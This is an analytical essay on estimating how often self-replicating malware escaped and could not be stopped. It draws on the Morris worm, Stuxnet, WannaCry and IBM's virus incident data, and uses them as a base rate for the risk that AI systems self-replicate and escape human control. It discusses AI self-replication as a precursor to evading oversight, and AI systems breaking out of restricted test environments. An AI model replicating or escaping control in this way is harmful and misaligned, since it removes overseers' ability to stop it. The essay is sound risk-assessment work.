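# Constructing a base rate of uncontainable releases from malware history

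## Why count escaped malware, and what a base rate needs

A computer virus or worm is a program that copies itself to other files or machines. People have released such programs since the early 1980s. Most infected few machines or none. A handful spread around the world, and some of those kept spreading after defenders had learned how to remove them. The base rate is the share of all self-spreading programs ever released that nobody could stop.

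That share would be a base rate, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines as the historical frequency of an event. It interests analysts who estimate the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). Self-replication is one link between malware and this risk. Self-replicating malware has a record of more than forty years. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluates self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control.

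Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. The malware share gives a first guess at the second term, here the probability that defenders fail once a self-copying program is loose. Analysts would rather get that probability by testing AI systems in conditions close to real use, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls such test environments intractable.

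### Numerator, denominator and reference class

A base rate divides the number of events of interest by the number of opportunities for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people wrote 1,000 self-spreading programs over twenty years and that five of them escaped and were not stopped. The rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent. Now suppose that 600 of the programs had no chance to escape because they only ever ran on machines belonging to their authors and to researchers. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from an epidemiology textbook, limits the denominator to the population at risk, so new cases of ovarian cancer are divided by the number of women rather than the number of people. Under this rule, the rate becomes 5 in 400, or 1.25 percent. If a search of old incident reports then turns up five more forgotten cases, the rate becomes 10 in 400, or 2.5 percent, which is five times the first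 estimate for the same history.

The gap between programs written and programs at large is wide in the real record too. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, used six years of incident reports from several hundred thousand PCs that IBM monitored. Thousands of viruses were known by then for DOS, the usual PC operating system of the time, but fewer than 10 percent of them had turned up in an incident on those machines. Researchers call a virus "in the wild" if it infects ordinary users' machines, and a zoo virus if it exists only in collections. An analyst who divides by all known viruses will get a rate at least ten times lower than one who divides by those found in IBM's incidents. IBM's figure probably understates how many viruses were in the wild, though. The PCs belonged to large, mostly American companies that handled virus incidents centrally, and a virus that circulated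 among students in another country could easily have missed them all.

Choosing a denominator also means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency serves as a guide to the new one. Any single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so the probability an analyst assigns to it depends on how the analyst classifies it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability, including the subjective one, and not just for frequentism. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a later reply, holds that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case.

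The base rate depends heavily on which class of events is counted. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) includes a list of seventeen major worms from 1998 to 2023, taken from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen date from before 2005, almost two a year, and the other four from 2005 to 2023, about one every five years. The earlier rate is roughly nine times the later one. Halstead and Righetti attribute much of the decline to better defences, such as email filtering and automatic software updates, which would make the later years the better guide to a worm that attacks ordinary Windows machines today. The choice is less clear for a program of an unfamiliar kind, because it might meet defences as immature as those of 2001.

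### Viruses, worms and botnets

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a segment of machine code that copies itself, sometimes in modified form, into other programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs too and can infect more programs. A worm is a complete program that needs no host and travels from machine to machine over a network without altering other programs. Spafford's standard example of a damaging worm is the Internet Worm of November 1988, which copied itself onto thousands of machines and clogged them.

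Other writers define viruses and worms differently. Halstead and Righetti call any malware a worm if it can move between systems without the attacker having to break into each one separately, including malware that spreads only when people open an email attachment. Fred Cohen, who gave the term "computer virus" its first formal definition in 1983, defined it so broadly that, by Spafford's reading, it includes compilers and text editors. The boundary between virus and worm matters little for a count of releases, and the word "replicator" covers both. A replicator is a program that copies itself to other machines or files, and it need not be hostile. The first programs called "worms", which John Shoch and Jon Hupp described at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in 1982, delivered mail and reclaimed disk space. An analyst has to choose whether to include such programs in the denominator.

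The event to count is the release, when a replicator first runs on machines that its author does not control. What happens next depends partly on whether the author keeps control of the replicator itself. Some worms turn the machines they infect into a botnet, a network of computers that an operator controls and typically uses to send spam or flood websites with traffic. The operator sends instructions through a command server, which the infected computers contact. Conficker, a 2008 worm, built a botnet of about 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti report that its operators never used it for a significant attack, for fear of criminal consequences. Defenders can cut the operator off by seizing a command server, but the worm may keep spreading because it does not always need the operator to copy itself.

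### The reproduction number

Whether a replicator takes hold depends on how fast it infects machines compared with how fast people clean them. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infected machine causes before someone cleans it. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With R at 2, one infected machine leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. With R at 0.5, a thousand infected machines cause 500 new infections, then 250, and the outbreak ends after about a thousand new infections in total.

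Solomon, in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, gets this threshold from a one-line model. Let p be the fraction of PCs that carry the virus, I the rate at which an infected PC passes it on, and D the rate at which people detect and remove it. Then

dp/dt = I·p·(1 − p) − D·p

A new infection requires an infected PC to meet a clean one, so the infection rate is proportional to p·(1 − p). A removal requires only an infected PC, so the removal rate is proportional to p. The infected fraction stops changing at p = 0 or p = 1 − D/I. If D is larger than I, the second value is negative and the virus dies out. An infected PC stays infected for 1/D units of time on average and, while nearly all other PCs are clean, passes the virus on at rate I. R is therefore I/D, and Solomon's condition for dying out, D larger than I, is equivalent to R below 1.

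White and colleagues find the same threshold in a model that includes chance. They call the two rates the virus's birth rate and death rate. In their simulation of 100 machines, a virus whose birth rate was five times its death rate spread and then levelled off (Solomon's formula puts the plateau at 80 percent), and one whose birth rate was 10 percent below its death rate infected a few machines and died out. A virus above the threshold can still die out early. In the simplest model of this type, a virus that starts on one machine dies out with probability 1/R, which is one time in five when R is 5. A release that died out is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have stopped it. Many replicators never had an R above 1, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives this as part of the reason so few known viruses appeared in real incidents.

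R also depends on the malware's surroundings, so it can fall without anyone intending it. The Brain virus of 1986 spread around the world on diskettes and later became rare. Solomon credits detection, because Brain wrote its own name into the label of every infected diskette and users learned what the label meant. White and colleagues credit hardware. Brain did not infect the startup area of hard disks, and once PCs had hard disks, people seldom started them from a diskette. Better detection would raise D and the hardware change would lower I, and either could bring R under 1. People stopped the virus only in Solomon's account, so an analyst has to decide whether a decline caused by new hardware counts as containment.

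### Three rates that are easy to confuse

People use "base rate" for at least three different fractions. The table continues the invented example of 400 releases over twenty years, ten of them uncontained, meaning that nobody stopped them within some stated time. Each of the ten is assumed to have infected 1 million out of 100 million machines.

| Quantity | Fraction | Invented example | Real figure of the same form |
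|---|---|---|---|
| Share of releases | uncontained releases ÷ all releases | 10 ÷ 400 = 2.5% | Under 10% of known DOS viruses seen in incidents (White and colleagues) |
| Events per year | uncontained releases ÷ years | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 a year | Two billion-dollar worm attacks since 2009, about 13% a year (Halstead and Righetti) |
| Chance per machine | infections ÷ machine-years | 10 million ÷ 2 billion = 0.5% a year | Stoned virus: at most about 0.5 incidents per 1,000 PCs per quarter (White and colleagues) |

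None of the real figures measures uncontained releases. The annual figure is the closest to what an AI analyst might use. It comes from Halstead and Righetti's count of data-damaging worms that cost at least a billion dollars, which includes only WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Two events in about sixteen years give a rate of 0.125 a year. But an accidental kill switch in WannaCry halted the attack after seven hours, so the count includes a worm that was very expensive but was stopped. An analyst also can't convert the 13 percent into a share of releases, because the count leaves out worms that did little damage.

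The share and the annual number can also change at different rates. White and colleagues put the number of new viruses in 1995 at three to four a day, which is more than a thousand a year. If each had been a release, a share of one in a thousand would have meant about one uncontained release a year. If AI tools make replicators easier to write, the annual number could rise steeply while the share stays flat or falls.

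Another weakness of rates per machine is that they depend on how hard people look for infections. In early 1992, news stories predicted that a virus named Michelangelo would wipe huge numbers of disks on March 6. Worried owners checked their PCs, and incident reports reached unprecedented levels in the two weeks before that date. White and colleagues explain that people were finding infections that had sat unnoticed for days or weeks, and that the viruses were not spreading any faster. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. The AI counterpart is a rate per run, the share of test runs in which a system got out of its bounds, and it too will depend on how closely someone reads the logs.

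Converting one kind of rate into another requires a figure for exposure. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 aircraft-years. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times, that limit allows about one catastrophic failure every eleven years. The same arithmetic applies to a small chance per run in an AI system that performs millions of runs. Murray and colleagues multiply three terms, the first of which already includes the frequency of releases. The second term should therefore be the share, because using an annual number there would count that frequency twice.

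To estimate the share of released replicators that proved uncontainable, an analyst first defines "uncontainable", because writers disagree about what counts as an escape and every later count depends on the definition. The analyst then estimates the denominator, which is the number of replicators people released, most of which left little trace. The next step is to search for cases that never became famous, since lists such as Johansmeyer's select for damage and a replicator can persist for years without doing much. The analyst checks whether anyone ever stopped each candidate, then calculates the share and an interval around it before applying the rate to AI loss of control and comparing it with counts of incidents involving AI systems themselves.

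## Deciding what counts as an uncontainable release

Writers who call a replicator "escaped" usually mean that it spread further than its author intended, that its author could no longer recall it, that it turned up on ordinary users' machines, or that it spread fast enough to sustain itself. A program can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. None of them covers whether anyone could have stopped the program, so an analyst also has to define how an outbreak ends.

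### Spread beyond the author's bounds

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a clear case from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers on one network. Each copy of the worm, called a segment, queried machines one after another to find an idle one. It then sent that machine a command to restart and load its program over the network, and supplied a copy of itself as the program. The segments stayed in contact and replaced any that stopped responding. A worm had a set number of segments, so it should have stopped growing once it reached that number.

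One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. The next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed, and any machine they restarted ran briefly, joined the worm and crashed again. They guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment crashed on starting while the surviving ones kept looking for replacements. They could not tell which machines still ran the worm, and some were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that told every segment to quit. When they sent it, the worm stopped everywhere, but 100 machines around the building had crashed.

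The bounds are harder to establish when the author is anonymous. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran, carried a record of every machine it had infected. *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. The infections were spread over 1,800 network domains, and Symantec concluded that the worm had "clearly escaped the original organizations". Some of its features look like deliberate limits. It spread over local networks and on USB sticks, deleted itself from a stick after the third infection, and had a date after which it would stop spreading. But Symantec also suggests that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach computers that were on no network, in which case Stuxnet never exceeded their intentions.

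Knowing the author doesn't always help either. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Internet Worm of November 1988, now usually called the Morris worm. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, gives his goal as demonstrating weaknesses in network security. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) treats his purpose as unknown. By the court's account, he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he set no limit on the number of machines but tried to limit the number of copies on each one. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. Morris feared that administrators would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would check each machine, and computers filled up with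 copies until they crashed. An analyst can therefore code the worm as an escape, because it made too many copies, or as a program that spread to the machines its author meant it to reach.

Some replicators have no author whose intentions could matter. Gordon reports in *What is Wild?* that macro viruses, which live in documents such as Word files, often still work after random corruption and so become new variants that nobody wrote.

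### Loss of recall

Under the second definition, a replicator has escaped once its author can't stop it. The Xerox worm does not qualify, since one packet ended it. The Morris worm does, and Orman notes that it had no point of control. When Morris saw how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* times the message at 12:34 a.m. Pacific time on November 3, about six and a half hours after the release. The message then sat for almost two days behind a gateway that operators had shut down to fight the worm.

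Other people stopped the worm. According to Seeley's chronology, staff at Berkeley had worked out two of its methods of attack within three hours of its release. Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a repair for the mail program after about nine hours and one for the "finger" service, which the worm also exploited, after about 25. Spafford (1991) reports that the disruption lasted many days and that the worm was eradicated. The failure of the worm's author to recall it is therefore little evidence about whether it was containable. The definition fits AI loss of control badly for the same reason, because loss of control means that people in general, not just the developer, can't stop a system.

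An author can also lose the ability to recall malware after releasing it. Stuxnet contacted two command servers from which its operators could send new code, and it contained a routine for uninstalling itself, so the operators could perhaps have removed it from any infected machine with an internet connection. They lost that option in 2010 or early 2011, when the servers' addresses began to point elsewhere. Symantec describes this change as a way to keep the attackers from controlling infected computers.

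### "In the wild"

The third definition has a longer history, which Gordon traces. David Chess, a researcher at IBM, used the phrase "in the wild" informally in 1990 or 1991 for viruses that had caused real incidents. Alan Solomon remembers using it on the telephone in Britain at about the same time. The phrase appeared formally in a 1992 paper by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, who showed that a small number of viruses caused most incidents.

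The phrase caught on because antivirus testers needed it. They had been scoring products on how much of a virus collection they detected, although most viruses in the collections were not spreading. The trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* compiled a separate test set of viruses that readers had reported and others that researchers believed to be spreading. Joe Wells then extended the idea internationally with the WildList, a regular list of viruses reported by antivirus specialists in many countries. A virus got onto the main list if at least two participants had reported it. Each report had to be based on an incident from which the participant had received and identified a sample.

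The two-reporter rule greatly lowers the count. The February edition of *PC Viruses in the Wild* (WildList, 1995) lists 197 viruses reported by 16 participants. Only 106 of these are on the main list. The other 91 each had a single reporter, who had seen the virus at more than one site. One of the 91 was Finnish_Sprayer, which only the participant in Iceland had reported. The July 1997 edition (Wells, 1997) has it on the main list with five reporters. The WildList had 45 participants by then, so the virus may have spread, or more people may have been looking.

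The rule for removing a virus from the list also changed. In 1995 Wells removed a virus if nobody had reported it for over a year. In 1997 he expected participants to withdraw their names from a virus they had not seen in "a year and a half or so". A virus that went unreported for 15 months could therefore be dropped from the list under the first rule but stay on it under the second.

Gordon compares three schemes for certifying antivirus products, each of which defined "in the wild" differently. The National Computer Security Association, an American company, required products to detect every virus on a main list that was two months old. *Secure Computing* magazine's Checkmark scheme used a list three months old, and its testers could add viruses at their discretion. A proposed British government scheme, ITSEC, dropped the two-reporter rule. It counted a virus as in the wild if it had caused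 recorded attacks, and as "common" if such reports were frequent, with a national authority to decide. Using older lists delayed the requirement to detect new viruses. Researchers discovered the Concept virus, which spread in Word documents, in July 1995. It reached the WildList on September 10, but a scheme using a two-month-old list would not have required products to detect it until November 10.

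Some people argued for a much broader meaning, in which every virus was in the wild because anyone could download it from an exchange site. Gordon had compared the viruses on such sites with those in real incidents in 1992 and 1993, and most of the viruses on the sites were not spreading.

The main problem with using "in the wild" for a base rate is that it records whether a virus is present but not whether anyone tried to stop it. All 16 participants reported Michelangelo in 1995, and 21 of 45 were still listed as reporting it in July 1997, five years after the scare over it. Certified products had to detect it throughout that period, but it remained in the wild because many computer owners did not run a scanner.

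### Self-sustaining spread

A replicator can be counted as escaped if its reproduction number, R, is above 1. This definition doesn't depend on the author's intentions or a panel of reporters, but it works only with the starting value of R. In Solomon's model, R starts at I/D. Once a fraction p of PCs carry the virus, only a fraction 1 − p of an infected PC's contacts are with clean machines, so R falls to (I/D)(1 − p). At the plateau R is exactly 1, so even a virus that has settled on 80 percent of all PCs no longer meets the definition.

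The Xerox worm probably fails even then. If Shoch and Hupp guessed right about the corrupted copy, the machines that crashed infected nothing further, and a few surviving segments did all the damage. A replicator can evidently crash nearly every machine within reach without sustaining itself from one generation to the next. The Morris worm, by contrast, started with R far above 1 but ended within days because defenders brought R down by patching and cleaning machines.

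### How an outbreak ends

Public health specialists have had to define with some care what counts as ending a disease, because they spend money on trying to do it. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out five terms from a 1997 workshop, and they carry over to software fairly well.

| Term | Meaning for a disease | Counterpart for a replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts keep cases at a locally acceptable level and have to continue | Scanners and patches keep infections low, and infections rise if people stop using them |
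| Elimination of disease | A defined area has no cases of the illness, and efforts have to continue | Copies still run on a network but do no damage |
| Elimination of infections | A defined area has no new infections, and efforts have to continue | A company clears its own network and keeps filtering, because copies elsewhere could get back in |
| Eradication | The world has no new infections, permanently, and efforts can stop | No copy runs anywhere, so spread cannot resume without a new release |
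| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Nobody holds even a stored sample |

Dowdle gives smallpox as the example of eradication but gives no example of extinction. Extinction is just as unlikely for malware. Wells eventually required participants to submit a sample the first time they reported a virus, so any virus admitted under that rule survived in at least one collection.

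Containment, in the sense of stopping further spread whether or not copies remain, falls between these terms. It needs a separate name because of cases like Stuxnet, which was contained but not eradicated. Stuxnet's stop date was June 24, 2012. Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) quotes a Symantec manager who explained that the code still ran after that date, but first checked the date on the infected machine and no longer copied itself to USB sticks. Dowdle defines eradication by new infections, so a permanent halt of this kind would come close to qualifying, but copies kept running. Kleissner & Associates, a Czech security firm, acquired two of the domains that Stuxnet contacted and pointed them at its own servers (a setup known as a sinkhole). SecurityWeek reports that the firm counted at least 153 infected machines in 2013 and 2014, nearly half in Iran.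 A copy on a machine with its clock set to 2011 could presumably still spread.

Dowdle's definitions of control, elimination and eradication all require the reduction to result from "deliberate efforts". By that standard, if the Brain virus disappeared because of new hardware, an analyst should record it as having died out rather than as contained.

### Uncontained and uncontainable

A release is uncontained if nobody stopped it within a stated time, and uncontainable if nobody could have stopped it in that time with the means available. Calling a release uncontainable is a much stronger claim, and the program's persistence doesn't establish it.

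Disease control has the same gap. In 1993 an international task force evaluated more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six of them eradicable. Dowdle writes that in theory all of them would be eradicable with the right tools, and that a new tool can completely change the verdict on a disease. He names three main technical conditions: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test that finds infections, and no reservoir outside humans. For a replicator, the equivalents would be a patch or removal tool, a scanner or sinkhole, and no store of infected backups or forgotten diskettes. Meeting these conditions is not enough, because an eradication programme also needs money that has other uses, and political commitment from beginning to end.

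Malware can persist for equally ordinary reasons. Finding the last copies costs money, the owners of infected machines may not notice any harm, and removing the copies requires permission. The Register (2015) reports that six of the remaining Stuxnet infections were on machines tied to industrial control systems, where an outsider who deleted files could do real damage. The American statute applied in the Morris case punished intentional unauthorized access that caused losses of $1,000 or more, and the Second Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the intruder intended the loss. A defender who broke into strangers' computers to delete a worm and crashed some of them could have violated the same statute. Long-lived worms such as Conficker need to be checked individually for such obstacles.

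"The means available" also needs a limit in the other direction. In John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which Shoch and Hupp quote at the start of their paper, a character explains that a worm can't be killed "short of demolishing the net". If demolishing the network counts as available, no replicator is uncontainable. But if only the measures that defenders actually used count, every uncontained release is uncontainable. A workable reading includes any measure that people had or could have built in time, provided it would have done less harm than letting the program run. Cutting off part of a network can pass this test. Orman records that the operators of Milnet, the American military network, disconnected it from the Internet when they heard about the Morris worm.

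The best evidence that a release was uncontainable is a serious attempt to stop it that failed. If nobody tried to stop it, we know only that it was uncontained. A release that ended because of a flaw in its own code was containable, since the flaw did contain it, but it is little evidence that a similar program without the flaw could be contained.

### Two reference classes

People released some replicators intending them to spread, and built others to stay within limits that then failed. The two groups need separate denominators.

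Each release of a program meant to spread counts as one opportunity, and the analyst only has to determine whether anyone stopped it, but for a bounded program every run counts, including those that stayed within bounds. Shoch and Hupp report that after an initial test period their worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, some for weeks and one for more than a month. Runs like these never get into a list of malware, so an analyst who looks only at famous cases will find that bounded replicators always break out.

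The probability that a bounded program ends up uncontained is a product:

P(uncontained) = P(breach) × P(not stopped, given a breach)

For a program released to spread, the first factor is 1. This group has far more cases, but a second factor estimated from it may well be too high for bounded programs. Authors who want limits tend to build in a way to stop the program, such as the Xerox packet or Stuxnet's end date. Those who want spread build in resistance, as with Morris's one-in-seven rule, which was meant to defeat a defence that administrators might have tried.

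An AI developer who tests a system inside a restricted environment is in a similar position to Shoch and Hupp, while a criminal who releases an AI-driven worm belongs with the malware writers who wanted their programs to spread.

### Coding five cases

The last two worms in the set, WannaCry and NotPetya, are from 2017. Both used exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. NotPetya was a Russian attack designed to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world.

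| Case | Beyond its author's bounds? | Author unable to recall it? | In the wild? | Starting R above 1? | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | Yes | No | No, one site | Probably not | Its authors' stop packet, the next morning |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Only in copies per machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repairs and clean-up by administrators, within days |
| Stuxnet, 2009 | Probably | Partly, then fully | Yes | Yes | Its own stop date, June 24, 2012 |
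| WannaCry, 2017 | No known bounds | Probably | Yes | Yes | An accidental kill switch, after seven hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, if the bounds covered spread | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

"In the wild" here has its plain meaning of infecting ordinary users' machines. The Morris worm could not have qualified under Wells's rule, because the WildList covered only PC viruses and the worm attacked Unix systems.

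The Xerox worm's category changes the most from one definition to another. It is the clearest escape under the first definition but fails the other three. It may not be a release at all, because the machines belonged to colleagues at Xerox who had agreed to let worms use them. WannaCry fails the first definition because it had no known bounds to exceed, but it meets the definitions based on spread. Its kill switch was accidental, so it is not evidence that its creators could have recalled the worm, or that defenders would have halted a version without the switch.

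Whether NotPetya counts as an escape depends on what its developers were trying to limit. Attackers can confine where a worm does damage without confining where it copies itself. Stuxnet, for example, ran on any suitable Windows machine but sabotaged only a specific kind of industrial system. NotPetya escaped if its developers meant to keep the worm itself inside Ukraine, but if they cared only about where most of the harm fell, they aimed it badly. In either case, whether it was uncontained depends on when it stopped infecting new machines, not on how much damage it did.

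### A coding rule

A rule that two analysts could apply separately and get the same answer has to fix a time limit, name who must be able to stop the program, and set the residue it tolerates. One such rule is this:

*Count a release as uncontained if, one year after someone other than its author first identified it, it was still infecting new machines at more than 1 percent of its peak monthly rate. Count it as uncontainable only if people with adequate tools, money and legal authority also tried to stop it during that year and failed.*

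A release that falls below the 1 percent level within the year without anyone's effort goes into a separate category, "died out". It stays in the denominator but doesn't count as a success for the defenders.

The one-year limit is arbitrary, and a different limit could change how Stuxnet is classified. Virusblokada, a security company in Belarus, reported the worm on June 17, 2010. That August, Microsoft patched the flaw that let it spread by USB stick, but Symantec expected worms of this type to go on spreading through unpatched machines. Stuxnet was therefore probably still spreading a year after its discovery, so it counts as uncontained under the rule. Its stop date came two years and one week after discovery, so a two-year limit would probably also class it as uncontained, but a three-year limit would not. Measuring from release would give a longer time, since Symantec dates the first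 known infection to June 23, 2009, three years and a day before the worm stopped. Discovery is the better starting point for judging defenders, who can't act against a program they don't know about. An analyst more worried about programs that hide should also report the result measured from release.

The rule counts containment by anyone, including the malware's author, software companies, network operators and governments. If only the author's efforts counted, the Morris worm would be uncontained, even though administrators had fixes within about a day.

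The rule ignores leftover copies that run without spreading and allows a trickle of new infections. Disease control uses similar thresholds. The Carter Center, an American charity that works on disease eradication, describes the level at which a disease stops being a public health problem as "arbitrarily defined", and gives the example of leprosy at fewer than one case per 10,000 people. In conclusions published by the CDC, the US public health agency, a conference group wanted any claim of control to state the size of the reduction. The 1 percent figure is as arbitrary as the leprosy threshold, but it is explicit and an analyst can vary it. If the rule required eradication, Stuxnet would still count as uncontained in 2014 because of 153 machines, about 0.15 percent of the roughly 100,000 infected hosts that Symantec had counted in September 2010.

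Monthly infection counts don't exist for most old malware. The nearest substitute is a confirmed report of a new infection more than a year after discovery, which is a much easier test to meet. Form, Cascade, Stoned and dozens of other DOS viruses were on the WildList's main list in both February 1995 and July 1997, so they would all probably count as uncontained under this test. Hardly any would count as uncontainable, because scanners could find them and the owners of infected computers were free to remove them. Of the five cases in the table, only Stuxnet is probably uncontained, NotPetya is undecided, and none has been shown to be uncontainable.

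## Estimating how many self-spreading programs were released

An analyst can look for uncontained releases case by case, but nobody kept a list of all releases, and most probably ended before anyone noticed. Existing counts measure related things, and each differs from the number of releases for different reasons.

| Possible denominator | What it measures | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | Every replicator that anyone finished | Many never left their authors' machines, and nobody has a full count |
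| Programs collected | Distinct replicators held by antivirus researchers | Includes programs that nobody released and omits releases that nobody noticed |
| Programs released | The quantity the base rate needs | No direct record exists, and incident reports give only a minimum |
| Families | Groups of programs with shared code | One family can cover many releases, and most modern families do not replicate |
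| Samples | Distinct files | One replicator can produce thousands of different files |
| Years of exposure | The time in which releases could happen and persist | Unaffected by how many releases happened each year |

Only the years of exposure are easy to establish, but an analyst can't use them to tell a decade with few releases from one in which many releases failed. Exposure also matters for the share, because under the one-year rule in the previous section, a replicator first identified six months before the records end can't yet count as uncontained. The analyst should leave it out of the denominator.

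### What IBM counted

The best early figures come from an IBM laboratory, where Kephart, White and Chess logged virus incidents as they happened at the large, mostly American companies mentioned in the first section. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (March 1992), Kephart and White give three reasons the companies' reports were reliable: users ran antivirus software regularly, they knew what a virus was and whom to tell about one, and a central office collected their reports.

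An incident began when a virus entered an organisation from outside, and it included every infection that followed until staff found and removed the virus. Its size was the number of PCs infected. A virus caught on an incoming diskette before it infected anything counted as an incident of size zero. If the virus came back because the clean-up had missed a diskette, that was part of the original incident. The log therefore counted arrivals from outside separately from infected machines. A rival survey by the market research firm Dataquest asked companies to "record number" if they had found viruses on PCs or diskettes, and some gave figures of up to 100, which were probably counts of machines.

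This definition let Kephart and White draw conclusions about the rest of the world from one group of companies. The average incident reached 3.4 PCs when the companies were first introducing antivirus measures. In 1991 it reached 1.6, and 80 percent of incidents reached one PC or none. The viruses were hardly spreading inside the population (R was below 1), so nearly every incident must have started with a new arrival. Incidents involving rare viruses also seldom clustered in time or place, as they would have if the companies had been infecting each other.

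The log for 1991 contains 83 different viruses. Two of them, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34 percent of the incidents, and the ten most common caused 69 percent. Half of the other 73 appeared only once. IBM's collection held more than 700 viruses by then, and more than 600 of them had never appeared in an incident. The share of the collection that had ever appeared in one had stayed between 15 and 20 percent over the previous two years.

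The laboratory published two later figures, both lower.

| Date | Known PC viruses | Share seen in incidents | Where and when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1991 | More than 700 | 15 to 20% | On the monitored PCs, at any time |
| Mid-1995 | Thousands | Under 10% | On the monitored PCs, at any time |
| July 1997 | Well over 10,000 | Under 5% | Anywhere in the world, in the past year |

The 1995 figure is from White and colleagues. The last is from White, in *Getting Lucky*, a short article for general readers.

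All of these shares depend on whose PCs the researchers watched. Dataquest covered 618,000 PCs, more than IBM did, but found only 48 viruses in seven quarters. Kephart and White think part of the reason is that Dataquest surveyed only North America. Their log for 1991 has 83 viruses, 35 from North America and 69 from elsewhere, so only 21 appeared in both. If IBM had watched only North American PCs, it would have seen fewer than half as many viruses that year.

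### Why the share fell

The share in the table fell because the collection grew much faster than the number of viruses in circulation, so the decline doesn't show that fewer viruses were getting past defenders. IBM's monitored PCs encountered 83 viruses in 1991 and about 110 in the twelve months to June 1995. The rate of incidents was about the same in late 1991 and in 1995, at roughly one per 1,000 PCs per quarter. The last figure in the table also isn't comparable with the others, because it counts a single year of sightings from around the world.

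Part of that growth came from virus construction kits, which write the code for a new virus and so require little skill from the user. Bitdefender's *From Michelangelo to Self-Mutating Engine* reports that two kits appeared in the summer of 1992, a few months after IBM published its first figure. F-Secure's malware encyclopedia entry *PS-MPC* names 19 viruses from one of these kits and mentions about 200 others. That one kit produced more than a quarter as many viruses as IBM had in its collection at the start of 1992.

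Windows also unintentionally removed many viruses. White and colleagues divide DOS viruses into boot viruses, which infect the startup area of a disk, and file viruses, which infect programs. Only about 10 percent of known viruses were boot viruses. When IBM tested typical file viruses, Windows often failed to start on an infected PC. The owner then had to repair the machine or reinstall everything, which removed the virus even if the owner never knew it was there. Boot viruses mostly left Windows working and went unnoticed. File viruses fell from about half of all incidents to little more than a tenth within a few years, so most known viruses were of a type that could no longer spread well. White and colleagues concluded that antivirus software didn't cause this decline. Even old scanners detected all the common viruses, so scanning should have reduced both types, but boot viruses were becoming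 more common.

Slow spread is a less convincing explanation, because it lowered the 1991 figure as well as the 1995 one, and probably by more, since recent arrivals made up a larger part of the collection in 1991. DOS viruses took months or years to become widespread, so the newest ones in a collection had little time to reach IBM's PCs. Suppose the collection held 4,000 viruses in mid-1995, and the 1,200 that had arrived in the past year had not yet had a chance to appear on those PCs. If 10 percent of the whole collection had appeared, those 400 viruses would be 14 percent of the 2,800 older ones.

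The share of viruses seen in incidents measures how many spread far enough for someone to encounter them. A virus missing from IBM's log may never have been released, and one in the log may have disappeared a month later. Analysts can use these figures to estimate the number of releases, but the figures don't show how often defenders contained a virus.

### Zoo viruses and missing releases

The unseen viruses puzzled White as early as 1990. IBM had dozens of viruses by then but had seen only a handful in real incidents. As far as White knew, the rest had infected only people who infected themselves on purpose. Some were so badly written that they crashed the machine immediately, but many others spread well in laboratory tests, and a few were trivial variants of widely circulating viruses. When White asked what the difference could be, Chess suggested that the successful ones "just got lucky",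 and their later models supported this explanation.

An unseen virus may therefore be one that nobody released, or one that somebody released and that died out on the first few machines. (It may also have been circulating where IBM wasn't looking.) The collection can't separate these cases, and it contains no trace of viruses that died out before anyone captured a copy. If each virus had at most one release, then

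releases = viruses collected − viruses never released + releases never collected

The first error makes the collection too large as a count of releases, the second makes it too small, and the size of each is unknown. They could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that.

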